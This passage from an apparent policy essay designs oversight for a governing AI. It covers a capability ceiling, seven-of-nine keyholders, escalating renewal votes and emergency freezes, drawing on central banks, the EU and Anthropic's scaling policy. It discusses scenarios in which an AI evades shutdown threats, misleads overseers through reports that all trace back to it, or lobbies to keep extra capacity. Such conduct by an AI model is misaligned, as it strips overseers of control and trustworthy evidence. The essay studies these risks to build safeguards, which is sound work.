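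The communities could copy this for small adjustments to the baseline. They might set outer limits of 90 and 110 units and let an expert board move the ceiling within that range, for example to offset gains in efficiency. The board would publish its reasons and defend them before the assembly.

The record of a body that sets the ceiling would be harder to judge than a central bank's. When British inflation passed 11% in 2022, the published figures showed that the Bank of England had missed its 2% target. Nobody can count the attacks that would have happened if the ceiling had been ten units lower.

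The European Union lets the lower level of government challenge the higher one. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU should act only where its member states can't do the job well enough. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law breaks this principle. If their objections amount to a third of the available votes, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, gets a "yellow card" and must review the draft, though it may then keep the draft unchanged.

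Parliaments first reached the yellow-card threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to Monti II, a draft regulation on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because member governments didn't support the draft. After the next two yellow cards, in 2013 and 2016, the Commission kept its proposals. Rost also reports criticism that most of the objections to Monti II concerned the law's merits and had little to do with which level of government should make it.

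If the communities copied the yellow card, fourteen of the forty could force a review of a proposed raise. Monti II suggests that a purely advisory warning would matter mainly when the proposal was already likely to fail. A stronger version would stop the raise until the certifying body had answered the objections in writing. It would also need a much shorter deadline, because the yellow card's eight weeks is almost as long as the sixty-day raise.

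### Why the checks may fail together

The three checks on a central bank are separate because legislators and their staff can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that if an AI is so much more capable than its overseers that they can't judge it, all three checks weaken at once. Publishing the AI's reasoning doesn't help overseers who can't follow it. They can question the AI, but they won't know whether its answers are good. If they threaten to replace it or shut it down, they won't know when to act on the threat, and the AI may find a way around it.

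If each of three independent checks misses a bad decision 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if all three rely on the same analysts, and the AI fools those analysts 20% of the time, all three miss it 20% of the time. The three oversight bodies would then protect the communities little more than one would.

Speed can cause the same problem even when the overseers understand every decision they read. Gholinejad models human reviewers who can check only a fixed number of changes, so the share they check falls once an agent makes more than that. For example, auditors who can check 300 decisions a day can read everything if the AI makes 300 a day at 100 units, but only two thirds if it makes 450 a day at 150 units. An emergency raise therefore weakens the audit just when the AI becomes more dangerous, unless the communities also hire more auditors or make the AI work more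 slowly.

Rost considers the objection that his argument is circular. He takes his tests from democratic theory, which requires citizens to be able to understand and challenge those who govern them. He then applies these tests to an AI he has defined as far beyond human abilities, so it is bound to fail.

He gives two answers. First, the tests give varied results for existing institutions, whereas tests rigged to produce failure would have failed them all. Central banks mostly pass on accountability, emergency powers struggle on reversibility, and COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy. Second, he accepts that the tests embody democratic commitments, and proposes asking, for each failure, whether the AI arrangement or the theory is at fault. Perhaps political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have similar minds, and nobody noticed the assumption because it had always been true.

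The second answer is better. The first shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but the charge concerns the superhuman AI, where the result largely follows from Rost's definition. Under that definition, the checks stop working once the gap in ability is "radical". His argument is still a useful warning to anyone who counts oversight bodies without asking what they all depend on. But he leaves open how capable an AI must be before the gap becomes radical, which is what someone setting a ceiling would most like to know.

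Rost considers sanctions the most tractable of the three checks. An expiry clause makes one sanction, withdrawing extra permissions, easier still, because overseers can let the permissions run out without understanding the AI, as long as it can't interfere with the switches.

### Nine keyholders

The people who control the switches can also divide that power. Suppose the extra processors stay off until seven of nine keyholders turn their keys. A captured keyholder is one whom somebody has bribed, threatened, deceived or hacked. If each is captured with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least seven are captured is

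36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.000003,

or three in a million. Now suppose that nobody is captured, but each keyholder is unavailable with probability 0.1, perhaps because of illness or a broken connection. A needed raise fails if three or more are unavailable, which happens about 5.3% of the time. Other thresholds give different trade-offs:

| Keys needed out of nine | Chance that captured keyholders can force a raise | Chance that a needed raise fails |
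|---|---|---|
| 5 | 891 in a million | 0.09% |
| 6 | 64 in a million | 0.8% |
| 7 | 3 in a million | 5.3% |
| 8 | 0.08 in a million | 22.5% |
| 9 | 0.001 in a million | 61.3% |

If needed raises and attempted captures are equally common, going from six keys to seven is worthwhile only if a captured raise is more than 729 times as bad as a failed one. Going from seven to eight requires a ratio of more than 59,049. In the earlier delegation model, failing to raise the ceiling for a real threat had a harm of 0.061 and permanently losing control had a harm of 100, about 1,640 times as much. If every captured raise led to a permanent loss of control, seven keys would be the right number.

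All these figures depend on the keyholders being independent. Suppose a single event, such as a tampered update to software they all use or a forged threat report they all believe, has a 1% chance of capturing all nine. The chance of a captured raise is then at least 1%, more than 3,000 times the original figure. Requiring eight or nine keys doesn't reduce this risk, because the same event supplies all nine.

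Smaller groups can also fail together. Suppose the nine keyholders belong to three alliances of three, and each alliance has a 10% chance of being captured as a whole. Captured keyholders can force a raise only if all three alliances are captured, which has a one in a thousand chance. Now suppose each alliance instead has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable as a whole. Losing any one alliance stops a needed raise, which happens 27% of the time. Both failures are more likely than if keyholders failed independently.

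The communities would therefore gain more from making the nine keyholders less alike than from adding a tenth. They could choose people from rival alliances, give them equipment from different suppliers, and have some check the threat with sensors that the AI doesn't run. If all nine rely on the same AI-written report, a false report could mislead all of them.

### Should lowering be easier than raising?

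Lowering the ceiling can require fewer keys than the seven needed to raise it. If any three keyholders can lower it, a needed cut fails only when seven or more are unavailable, which happens three times in a million. But attackers who want a weak guardian then need to capture only three keyholders, and the chance that at least three are captured is 5.3%. Reducing the requirement from seven keys to three therefore makes a malicious cut, rather than a failed one, the more likely error.

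Three captured keyholders can also weaken the guardian by refusing to approve a raise. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of working for the attackers and, independently, a 10% chance of being unavailable, a needed raise fails about 24% of the time, compared with 5.3% if all the available keyholders are loyal.

The communities could reduce the danger by requiring more keyholders to approve cuts below the baseline. Any three keyholders could end an emergency raise and return the AI to 100 units, but going lower would take five. The chance that at least five are captured is about 0.09%. Three captured keyholders could still cancel a raise during a real attack, but they couldn't leave the communities with less protection than on an ordinary day.

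If a measure needs 32 of the assembly's forty votes, as in the last stage of an escalating majority, any nine communities can block it. Rogers and Bisarya think that an opposition should usually be able to delay and examine a measure, but not to block it forever. In Sweden, ten members of parliament can force a twelve-month pause on certain laws that affect fundamental rights. In Colombia, opponents of President Álvaro Uribe had no such right, so they stalled his plans with procedural tricks. Public support for one of his referendums fell from 81% to 46%.

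A twelve-month pause would make an emergency raise useless, but it would suit a permanent change to the baseline. A staggered vote could also slow a permanent change. In Sweden and the Netherlands, parliament must approve a constitutional amendment, wait for an election, and then approve it again. The communities could likewise vote twice on a new baseline, with each community electing new delegates between the votes. A majority acting out of fear would then have to win again after the fear had passed, and an emergency raise could deal with any urgent threat in the meantime.

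Where the votes come from matters more than how many there are. Thailand requires 20% of the opposition to consent to a constitutional amendment. The communities could require some of the votes for raising the baseline to come from outside the largest alliance. Rogers and Bisarya suggest letting a majority act at once if it has enough opposition support, and otherwise requiring it to win a second vote after an election.

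A high threshold can also protect a bad change. Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority to rewrite the political system, then required a two-thirds majority to undo the changes. Rogers and Bisarya compare this to a harpoon, which goes in easily but is very hard to pull out. A coalition in the assembly could do the same by raising the baseline with 21 votes and, on the same day, requiring 32 votes for any future cut. To prevent this, a rule that makes cuts harder should need at least as many votes to pass as it would require for a cut.

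High thresholds make change less frequent. They also keep each change small, because a measure has to win over people who are nearly satisfied already. The legal scholar Gilbert, in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, calls this second effect the incrementalism principle. Suppose three blocs of communities want baselines of 110, 150 and 200 units, and the present one is 100. If two blocs are enough, the second and third can agree on 150. If all three must agree, the first bloc will accept nothing above 120, because anything higher is further from 110 than the present baseline is.

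If threats grow so that every bloc wants 20 more units each year, the baseline can rise to about 120 in the first year and 140 in the second, while the middle bloc wants 150 and then 170. The baseline changes every year and is always too low. Gilbert argues that constitutions are most likely to fail when people's wishes keep moving in one direction like this. A governing AI may face this problem if weapons keep getting cheaper. The communities might then use emergency raises to make up the difference, or abandon the ceiling.

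If efficiency triples each year, the compute limit must be cut by two thirds every year to keep the capability ceiling where it was. A rule that allows only small cuts will let the ceiling rise. Regular adjustments should therefore need fewer votes than changes to who holds the keys or how many key holders must agree.

### Freezing the rules during an emergency

High thresholds protect the rules only if enough people object to changing them, and just after an attack too few may object. Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, note that President George W. Bush's approval reached 90% after 11 September 2001. They think a constitutional amendment limiting the rights of terrorism suspects might well have passed then, even though the American constitution is extremely hard to amend.

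Some countries prevent this by forbidding constitutional amendments during an emergency. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, lists twelve constitutions with such a ban in its *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017), including those of Poland, Spain and Ukraine. Poland also forbids changes to its election laws during an emergency. The opinion concerned Turkey, which had no such ban. Turkey had been in a state of emergency since a failed coup in July 2016, and in April 2017 about 51% of voters approved amendments that greatly increased the president's power.

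Albert and Roznai also give the case against a freeze, which is that a country may need to amend its constitution to deal with the crisis. Suppose an attack kills three of the nine keyholders and the rules don't say how to replace them. The remaining six can't approve a raise, and the freeze stops the communities from appointing anyone else. To avoid this, the communities would have to name substitutes in advance and rehearse the handover.

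If a freeze still allowed stricter limits, a hostile coalition could use that exception to require all nine keys, and needed raises would then fail 61% of the time. A freeze would also give people who wanted to block a reform a reason to keep the emergency going, so it is safer with a firm limit on how long a raise can last.

The case for freezing the rules is stronger for a governing AI than for a country, because the AI is at its most capable during a raise and may be supplying much of the evidence. If it wanted to keep its extra units, it could gain far more by persuading the communities to change the rules than by winning a single renewal.

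### Anthropic rewrites its own limit

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a recent example of a limit that a company set for itself and could amend. The first version, published in September 2023, was a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI, an AI governance research group, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level.

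Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment with narrower ones. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it now promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. Most of its other safety goals became public targets that it grades itself on.

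When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it gave three reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
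- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest level of security for model files as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. The new text also argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

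Critics replied that a promise is most valuable when it becomes hard to keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including a promise not to go ahead if that would be dangerous, and treated the change as a question of trust. Some other critics said employees had told them to regard the policy as a firm commitment, while others said the company was treating competition as unavoidable when it could push harder for rules that bind everyone.

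Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly before reaching the higher levels. Its argument about competitors may be correct. But a company that has to stop when it crosses a threshold also has a reason to find the evidence unclear. Anthropic says it took precautions in the unclear cases, and it did introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025, but outsiders had no way to make it do so.

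Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose changes to the policy. They also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough, so the same two people hold two of the six jobs. The board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of a risk report, but they can't stop a release.

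The company has since made some of the auditing more independent of its managers. According to Anthropic's (2026) list of versions, an April revision lets the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. By 8 July Anthropic had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision since February, although several of the changes were clarifications.

The forty communities could hear the same argument about competition. If a state outside their agreement is building a stronger AI, somebody will say that a ceiling of 100 units only helps the outsider, and may be right. The AI and the people who run it should not decide whether this is true. The communities should also require public notice before any change to the ceiling rules takes effect. Anthropic's rules allow it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did in February. With ninety days' notice, opponents could challenge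 a change while the old limit still applied.

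## What would a complete procedure look like, and where would it fail?

The procedure below is an invented example for the forty communities. It combines the parts from earlier sections, with untested round numbers. It ends a raise caused by a false alarm fairly early, but it also lets nine communities end a justified raise on day 194, whether they are cautious or planning an attack. The slower route to a permanent raise can close that gap only if the communities start on it almost at once.

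### The procedure

The ceiling limits how many searches the AI may make in response to a threat. As in the delegation example, the baseline is 0.8 (80 searches) and the emergency ceiling is 1.3 (130 searches).

1. An independent board certifies that a threat exists and that the AI can't meet it with eighty searches. This is day 0.
2. Seven of the nine keyholders then raise the ceiling to 1.3 for 14 days.
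3. The assembly can renew the raise for sixty days at a time. This takes 21 votes on day 14, 24 on day 74, 28 on day 134, and 32 on day 194 and at every later renewal.
4. If a vote fails, the extra permissions expire that night and the ceiling returns to 0.8. Auditors confirm that the permissions are gone, though they can't confirm that the AI has lost what it learned.
5. To raise the baseline itself, the assembly needs 27 votes twice, six months apart. It can lower the baseline again with 21.

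During a raise, nobody may change the number of votes or keys required, but the assembly may still vote on a new baseline. If a renewal fails, any new raise in the next six months needs as many votes from its first day as that renewal needed, so supporters can't start again at 21.

A permanent raise takes fewer votes than the last renewals, so a coalition of 27 to 31 communities that lost a renewal vote could pass a permanent raise instead. Only the six-month wait prevents this.

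The three cases produce these votes:

| Day | Votes needed | Real threat | False alarm | Hostile bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21 | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| 74 | 24 | 36 | 22, so the raise ends | 31 |
| 134 | 28 | 33 | – | 31 |
| 194 | 32 | 31, so the raise ends | – | 31, so the raise ends |

### A real threat that lasts 300 days

On day 0 a patrol captures a new type of drone. The board estimates that stopping the group behind it will take 120 searches, and seven keyholders raise the ceiling that evening. The attacks stop within weeks, but the group keeps running some hidden workshops until day 300.

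Support for the raise falls as the attacks recede, from 38 votes to 36, then 33, and finally 31 on day 194, which is one vote too few. For the last 106 days of the threat, the AI can make only 80 of the 120 searches.

The nine communities that refuse may have good reasons. Given the earlier figures, a community that puts the chance of permanently losing control slightly above six in ten thousand should refuse even if it is certain about the drones.

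Support for extending emergency powers showed a similar decline in Spain's parliament in 2020. The government can declare a state of alarm, the mildest of three kinds of emergency, for 15 days, and the lower house must authorise any extension, according to the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*. Catalan News' *Spanish Congress confirms state of alarm extended until April 11* (2020) reported that 321 of the 350 members voted for the first extension in March. In the next five votes, listed by the news site Spain in English, 270, 269, 178, 177 and 177 members voted in favour.

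On the forty communities' timetable, the day-74 vote would have been on 27 May and needed the support of 60% of members. The Spanish government had just under 51%, so the state of alarm would have ended 25 days earlier than it did. The comparison is rough, because the government only needed more yes votes than no votes and would have bargained harder if it had needed more. The restrictions were also easing by then, so the votes don't show how far support would fall under an unchanged threat.

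How officials count abstentions also matters. On 6 May, 178 members voted yes, 75 voted no and 97 abstained. The government won 70% of the votes cast, but had the support of only 51% of all members. The thresholds in the communities' procedure are based on all forty communities, so an abstention has the same effect as a refusal.

When Spain declared a new state of alarm that October, the government asked for a single six-month extension instead of a vote every two weeks. It won with 194 votes, although the main opposition party had wanted the state of alarm to end in December, according to The Local's *Spain parliament approves six month extension of state of emergency* (2020). Spanish law sets no length for an extension. The communities' rules need to set one, or the first comfortable majority could vote for a raise long enough to avoid later votes that would be harder to win.

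Even very broad support may not be enough on day 194. If each community independently has an 85% chance of supporting a justified renewal, the assembly reaches 28 votes more than 99% of the time but reaches 32 only 86% of the time. The raise needs 32 votes on both day 194 and day 254 to last all 300 days, which happens about 75% of the time if the communities make a new, independent decision at each vote.

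The permanent route needs 27 votes and 31 communities are willing, so the outcome depends only on timing. Six months is 181 to 184 days, depending on the starting date.

| First vote on a higher baseline | Second vote | Days of the threat with the ceiling at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | Day 195 to 198 | 1 to 4 |
| Day 74 | Day 255 to 258 | 61 to 64 |
| Day 134 | Day 315 to 318 | 106 |

To be sure of finishing by day 194, the assembly would have to hold its first vote by day 10, before it has met to renew the raise. If it held that vote on day 14, it could still finish close to day 194, but nobody would know then whether the threat will last thirty days or three hundred. If the freeze on rule changes also covered the baseline, the first vote couldn't take place until day 194, and the second vote would come at least 75 days after the threat ended.

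Even if the response succeeds and the drones are gone on day 300, a permanent baseline of 1.3 would remain until 21 communities vote to lower it. The assembly would have responded to a temporary threat with the kind of raise least likely to be reversed.

In this case the fast grant by the keyholders works well, since the AI can respond on the first day. The 32-vote threshold fails, and the shrinking majority gives sixty days' warning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments revisit their plans whenever conditions cross signposts agreed in advance. The communities could agree to call up their own patrols if a renewal gets fewer than 36 votes. The 33 votes on day 134 would trigger this in time for the patrols, but too late for the permanent route.

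The simplest fix is to stop the escalation at 28 votes. The raise then survives with 31 votes, and with 85% support the chance of failure at each vote drops from about 14% to less than 1%. But any stable coalition of 28 could then renew the raise indefinitely, which the last step is meant to prevent.

### A false alarm based on the AI's report

In the second case, the worst threat is still 1, but the AI reports that a group has built workshops for much more dangerous drones. The board's analysts summarise the report. The keyholders' advisers turn the summary into a briefing, and a border-watching program that the AI trained flags the same buildings. The board believes it has several sources and puts the probability that the threat has grown at 80%. The keyholders, who have read the same briefing, raise the ceiling.

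Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how something similar could happen in a military exercise. One AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, another puts the summary in a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend a response. If the label "exercise" gets lost, an officer sees three reports that agree because they all come from the same invented strike.

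The article also describes a false alarm on 9 November 1979, when the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command mistakenly sent out a recorded missile-attack scenario and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. The communities would need far longer to recognise a false alarm, because a missile attack soon either arrives or doesn't, while a search that finds no workshop may have missed a hidden one.

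Their own patrols can still learn something from finding nothing. If the workshops existed, the patrols might have a 70% chance of finding some trace of them in any sixty days. Each sixty days without a trace would then multiply the odds that the threat has grown by 0.3. Starting from 80% on day 14, the probability falls to 55% by day 74, 26% by day 134 and 10% by day 194.

How long the raise should last depends on *c*, the expected harm from losing control of the AI. In the delegation example, a community that puts *c* at 0.01 should support a raise as long as the probability is above 29%, while one that puts *c* at 0.04 should support it only if the probability is at least 71%. Suppose 22 communities use the first estimate and 18 use the second. All 40 vote yes on day 14. On day 74, only the first 22 vote yes, and the raise ends because it needs 24 votes.

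The rising majority therefore saves sixty days. With a threshold of 21, the same 22 communities would have kept the raise until day 134, reasoning correctly from what they knew. If everyone had set *c* to zero, the false alarm would have lasted until day 194.

The procedure fails at certification. The board is independent of the AI's operators, but everything it relies on traces back to the AI. Anyone who had recorded the source of each piece of evidence would have seen this on day 0.

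The communities could forbid the board to certify a threat without evidence from outside the AI. They would have to pay for separate sensors, and they would sometimes miss a real threat. Suppose half of all alarms are real, and that the separate evidence confirms 80% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. Using the earlier losses of 0.061 for missing a real threat and 0.011 for an unnecessary raise, the two policies compare as follows:

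- Approving every alarm has an average loss of 0.0055 + *c*.
- Requiring separate evidence has an average loss of about 0.0067 + 0.45*c*, because the communities miss a fifth of the real threats but raise the ceiling less than half as often.

Leaving aside the price of the sensors, the requirement is worthwhile if *c* is above about 0.002. On the earlier scale of harms, this corresponds to about a two in 100,000 chance of permanently losing control with each raise. People who think a raise is safer than that should accept the false alarms.

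The false alarm also leaves the communities worse prepared. If real drones appear on day 90, the rule against restarting prevents the keyholders from acting alone, and the assembly must find 24 votes before the AI can respond. An exception for threats confirmed entirely without the AI would help, though supporters of a failed raise would then look hard for a "new" threat. The procedure also has no step for dealing with an AI that has misled the board, so the AI goes back to eighty searches and its next report reaches the same analysts.

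### An attack by communities that want the guardian weak

Nine communities plan to seize a neighbour's reservoir, and they need the AI to be too weak to stop them. On day 0 a patrol finds some of their drones but can't tell who owns them. The board certifies the threat anyway, because it only has to establish that the drones exist and that eighty searches won't be enough.

Fortunately, the board doesn't have to name a culprit. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited public anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. Players had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart, and they struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond usefully. The games can't show how long a real investigation would take,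 but they are a reason not to make the first 14 days depend on one.

The nine vote against every renewal and give the same reasons as the cautious communities in the first case. The other 31 can outvote them on days 14, 74 and 134, but on day 194 renewal needs 32 votes. The ceiling falls that night, and the bloc attacks on day 195. It only had to stay united and wait for a date everyone knew in advance, without bribing or hacking anyone. If three of the nine keyholders had come from the bloc, the bloc could have stopped the raise on day 0.

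The final vote is 31 to 9 in both this case and the first. Any change to the required number of votes that lets the assembly override nine attackers also lets it override nine communities with an honest objection. The assembly could instead suspend the vote of a community that is planning an attack, but then a majority could silence an opponent by accusing it, and proof might take months.

The majority needs only one more vote, and a member of the bloc might also offer it in exchange for the AI no longer searching its territory.

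European Union members made a similar trade in September 2026. All 27 had to renew the Union's sanctions on Russian individuals and companies every six months. According to Il Foglio's *Brussels remains divided over sanctions against Russia* (2026), Slovakia demanded that two billionaires, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, come off the sanctions list. France unexpectedly supported it on Usmanov, and Luxembourg insisted on removing Fridman, who was suing it for €15 billion. Without a deal, more than 2,500 people and organisations could have come off the list.

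The ambassadors extended the sanctions for seven more days to continue their debate (The Straits Times, *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal*, 2026). They then removed both men from the list and extended the other sanctions for three years (The Insider, *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) presents the longer term as what the other members got in return.

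The sanctions stayed in place, but the Union gave up its next five required reviews of them. A similar deal in the assembly could exempt the workshops where the attackers keep their drones and replace the vote every sixty days with a yearly one.

The Union had already removed the veto for another measure, its freeze on about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets. Until December 2025, renewing the freeze required a unanimous vote every six months. That month, the Union adopted an open-ended freeze by qualified majority under Article 122, a treaty provision for economic crises. The freeze now continues until a qualified majority ends it, and the European Commission must review it for the first time by 31 December 2026.

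*Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis by the Swedish research institute SIEPS, says this sidelined the European Parliament and risked "bad blood" with outvoted members, who could block other decisions that need everyone's consent. The institute asked whether the sanctions on individuals might then expire. They nearly did nine months later, but the holdouts included France and Luxembourg, so resentment over the asset freeze probably wasn't the main reason.

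The freeze also carries a legal risk. Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp argue in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that it is really foreign policy, for which the treaties require unanimity. If an outvoted member persuaded a court of this, the ruling could undo the freeze and weaken the security for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. A reader replied that the case law is less clear than they suggest. The communities would avoid the legal problem by writing a majority route into their agreement from the start. But the expiry clause is meant to prevent an emergency raise from lasting until a majority ends it.

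The permanent route would almost save the other 31 here. They have enough votes, but if they held the first vote on day 14, the second would take place between day 195 and day 198, and the bloc would attack before the second vote. A seven-day bridge, like the one the European ambassadors used, would cover the gap. Its threshold would have to be only 27 votes, because a bridge that needed 32 would fail along with the renewal.

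Once the communities had such a bridge, however, they would have good reason to hold a first vote on a higher baseline on day 14 of every emergency, in case they needed it later. The six-month wait would then pass during the raise, while the AI was at its most capable and people were still afraid. In those emergencies, 27 votes would achieve what otherwise takes 32.

A hostile bloc may also try to remove the auditors. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). Weeks earlier, the panel had said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between the two countries (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*). Russia said the panel concentrated on trivial matters. The United States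 then began looking for another way to monitor the sanctions (Arms Control Association, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The communities' audit should therefore have no expiry date. Auditors whose mandate never ends may grow careless or partisan, so the assembly would still need a way to replace individual auditors.

The best warning in this case is which communities vote against renewal. If the same communities also turn away inspectors or ask for exemptions, the others should get their own patrols ready before day 194. This pattern is weaker evidence than the document trail in the false alarm, because a community may refuse an inspection simply to protect its independence.

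### Rehearsals and repairs

The communities could discover some of these failures by rehearsing before a real attack. RAND's games took an afternoon or less, and RAND has run 26 others about losing control of AI. Legislators can take part too. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which members and staff of two US House committees had to deal with attacks on ports, railways and airports. The forty delegates could rehearse day 194 with nine of them secretly playing the attackers. They would find out whether anyone could tell those nine from delegates with honest doubts, and whether the patrols could take over that night.

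| Failure | Warning sign | Repair | What the repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cautious communities end a justified raise | Support falls at each renewal | Stop the escalation at 28 votes | A coalition of 28 can renew the raise indefinitely |
| The board certifies an exaggerated threat | All the evidence comes from the AI | Require evidence from other sources | Money for sensors, and some real threats missed |
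| A false alarm delays the next real raise | A new threat appears within six months | Let keyholders act on evidence that owes nothing to the AI | Supporters of a failed raise look for a "new" threat |
| A hostile bloc attacks when the raise expires | Communities that refuse inspections also vote no | Add a seven-day bridge to the second permanent vote, and keep patrols ready | 27 votes can replace 32, and patrols are expensive |
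| A hostile bloc shuts down the audit | Communities under investigation try to end it | Give the audit no expiry date | Poor auditors are harder to remove |
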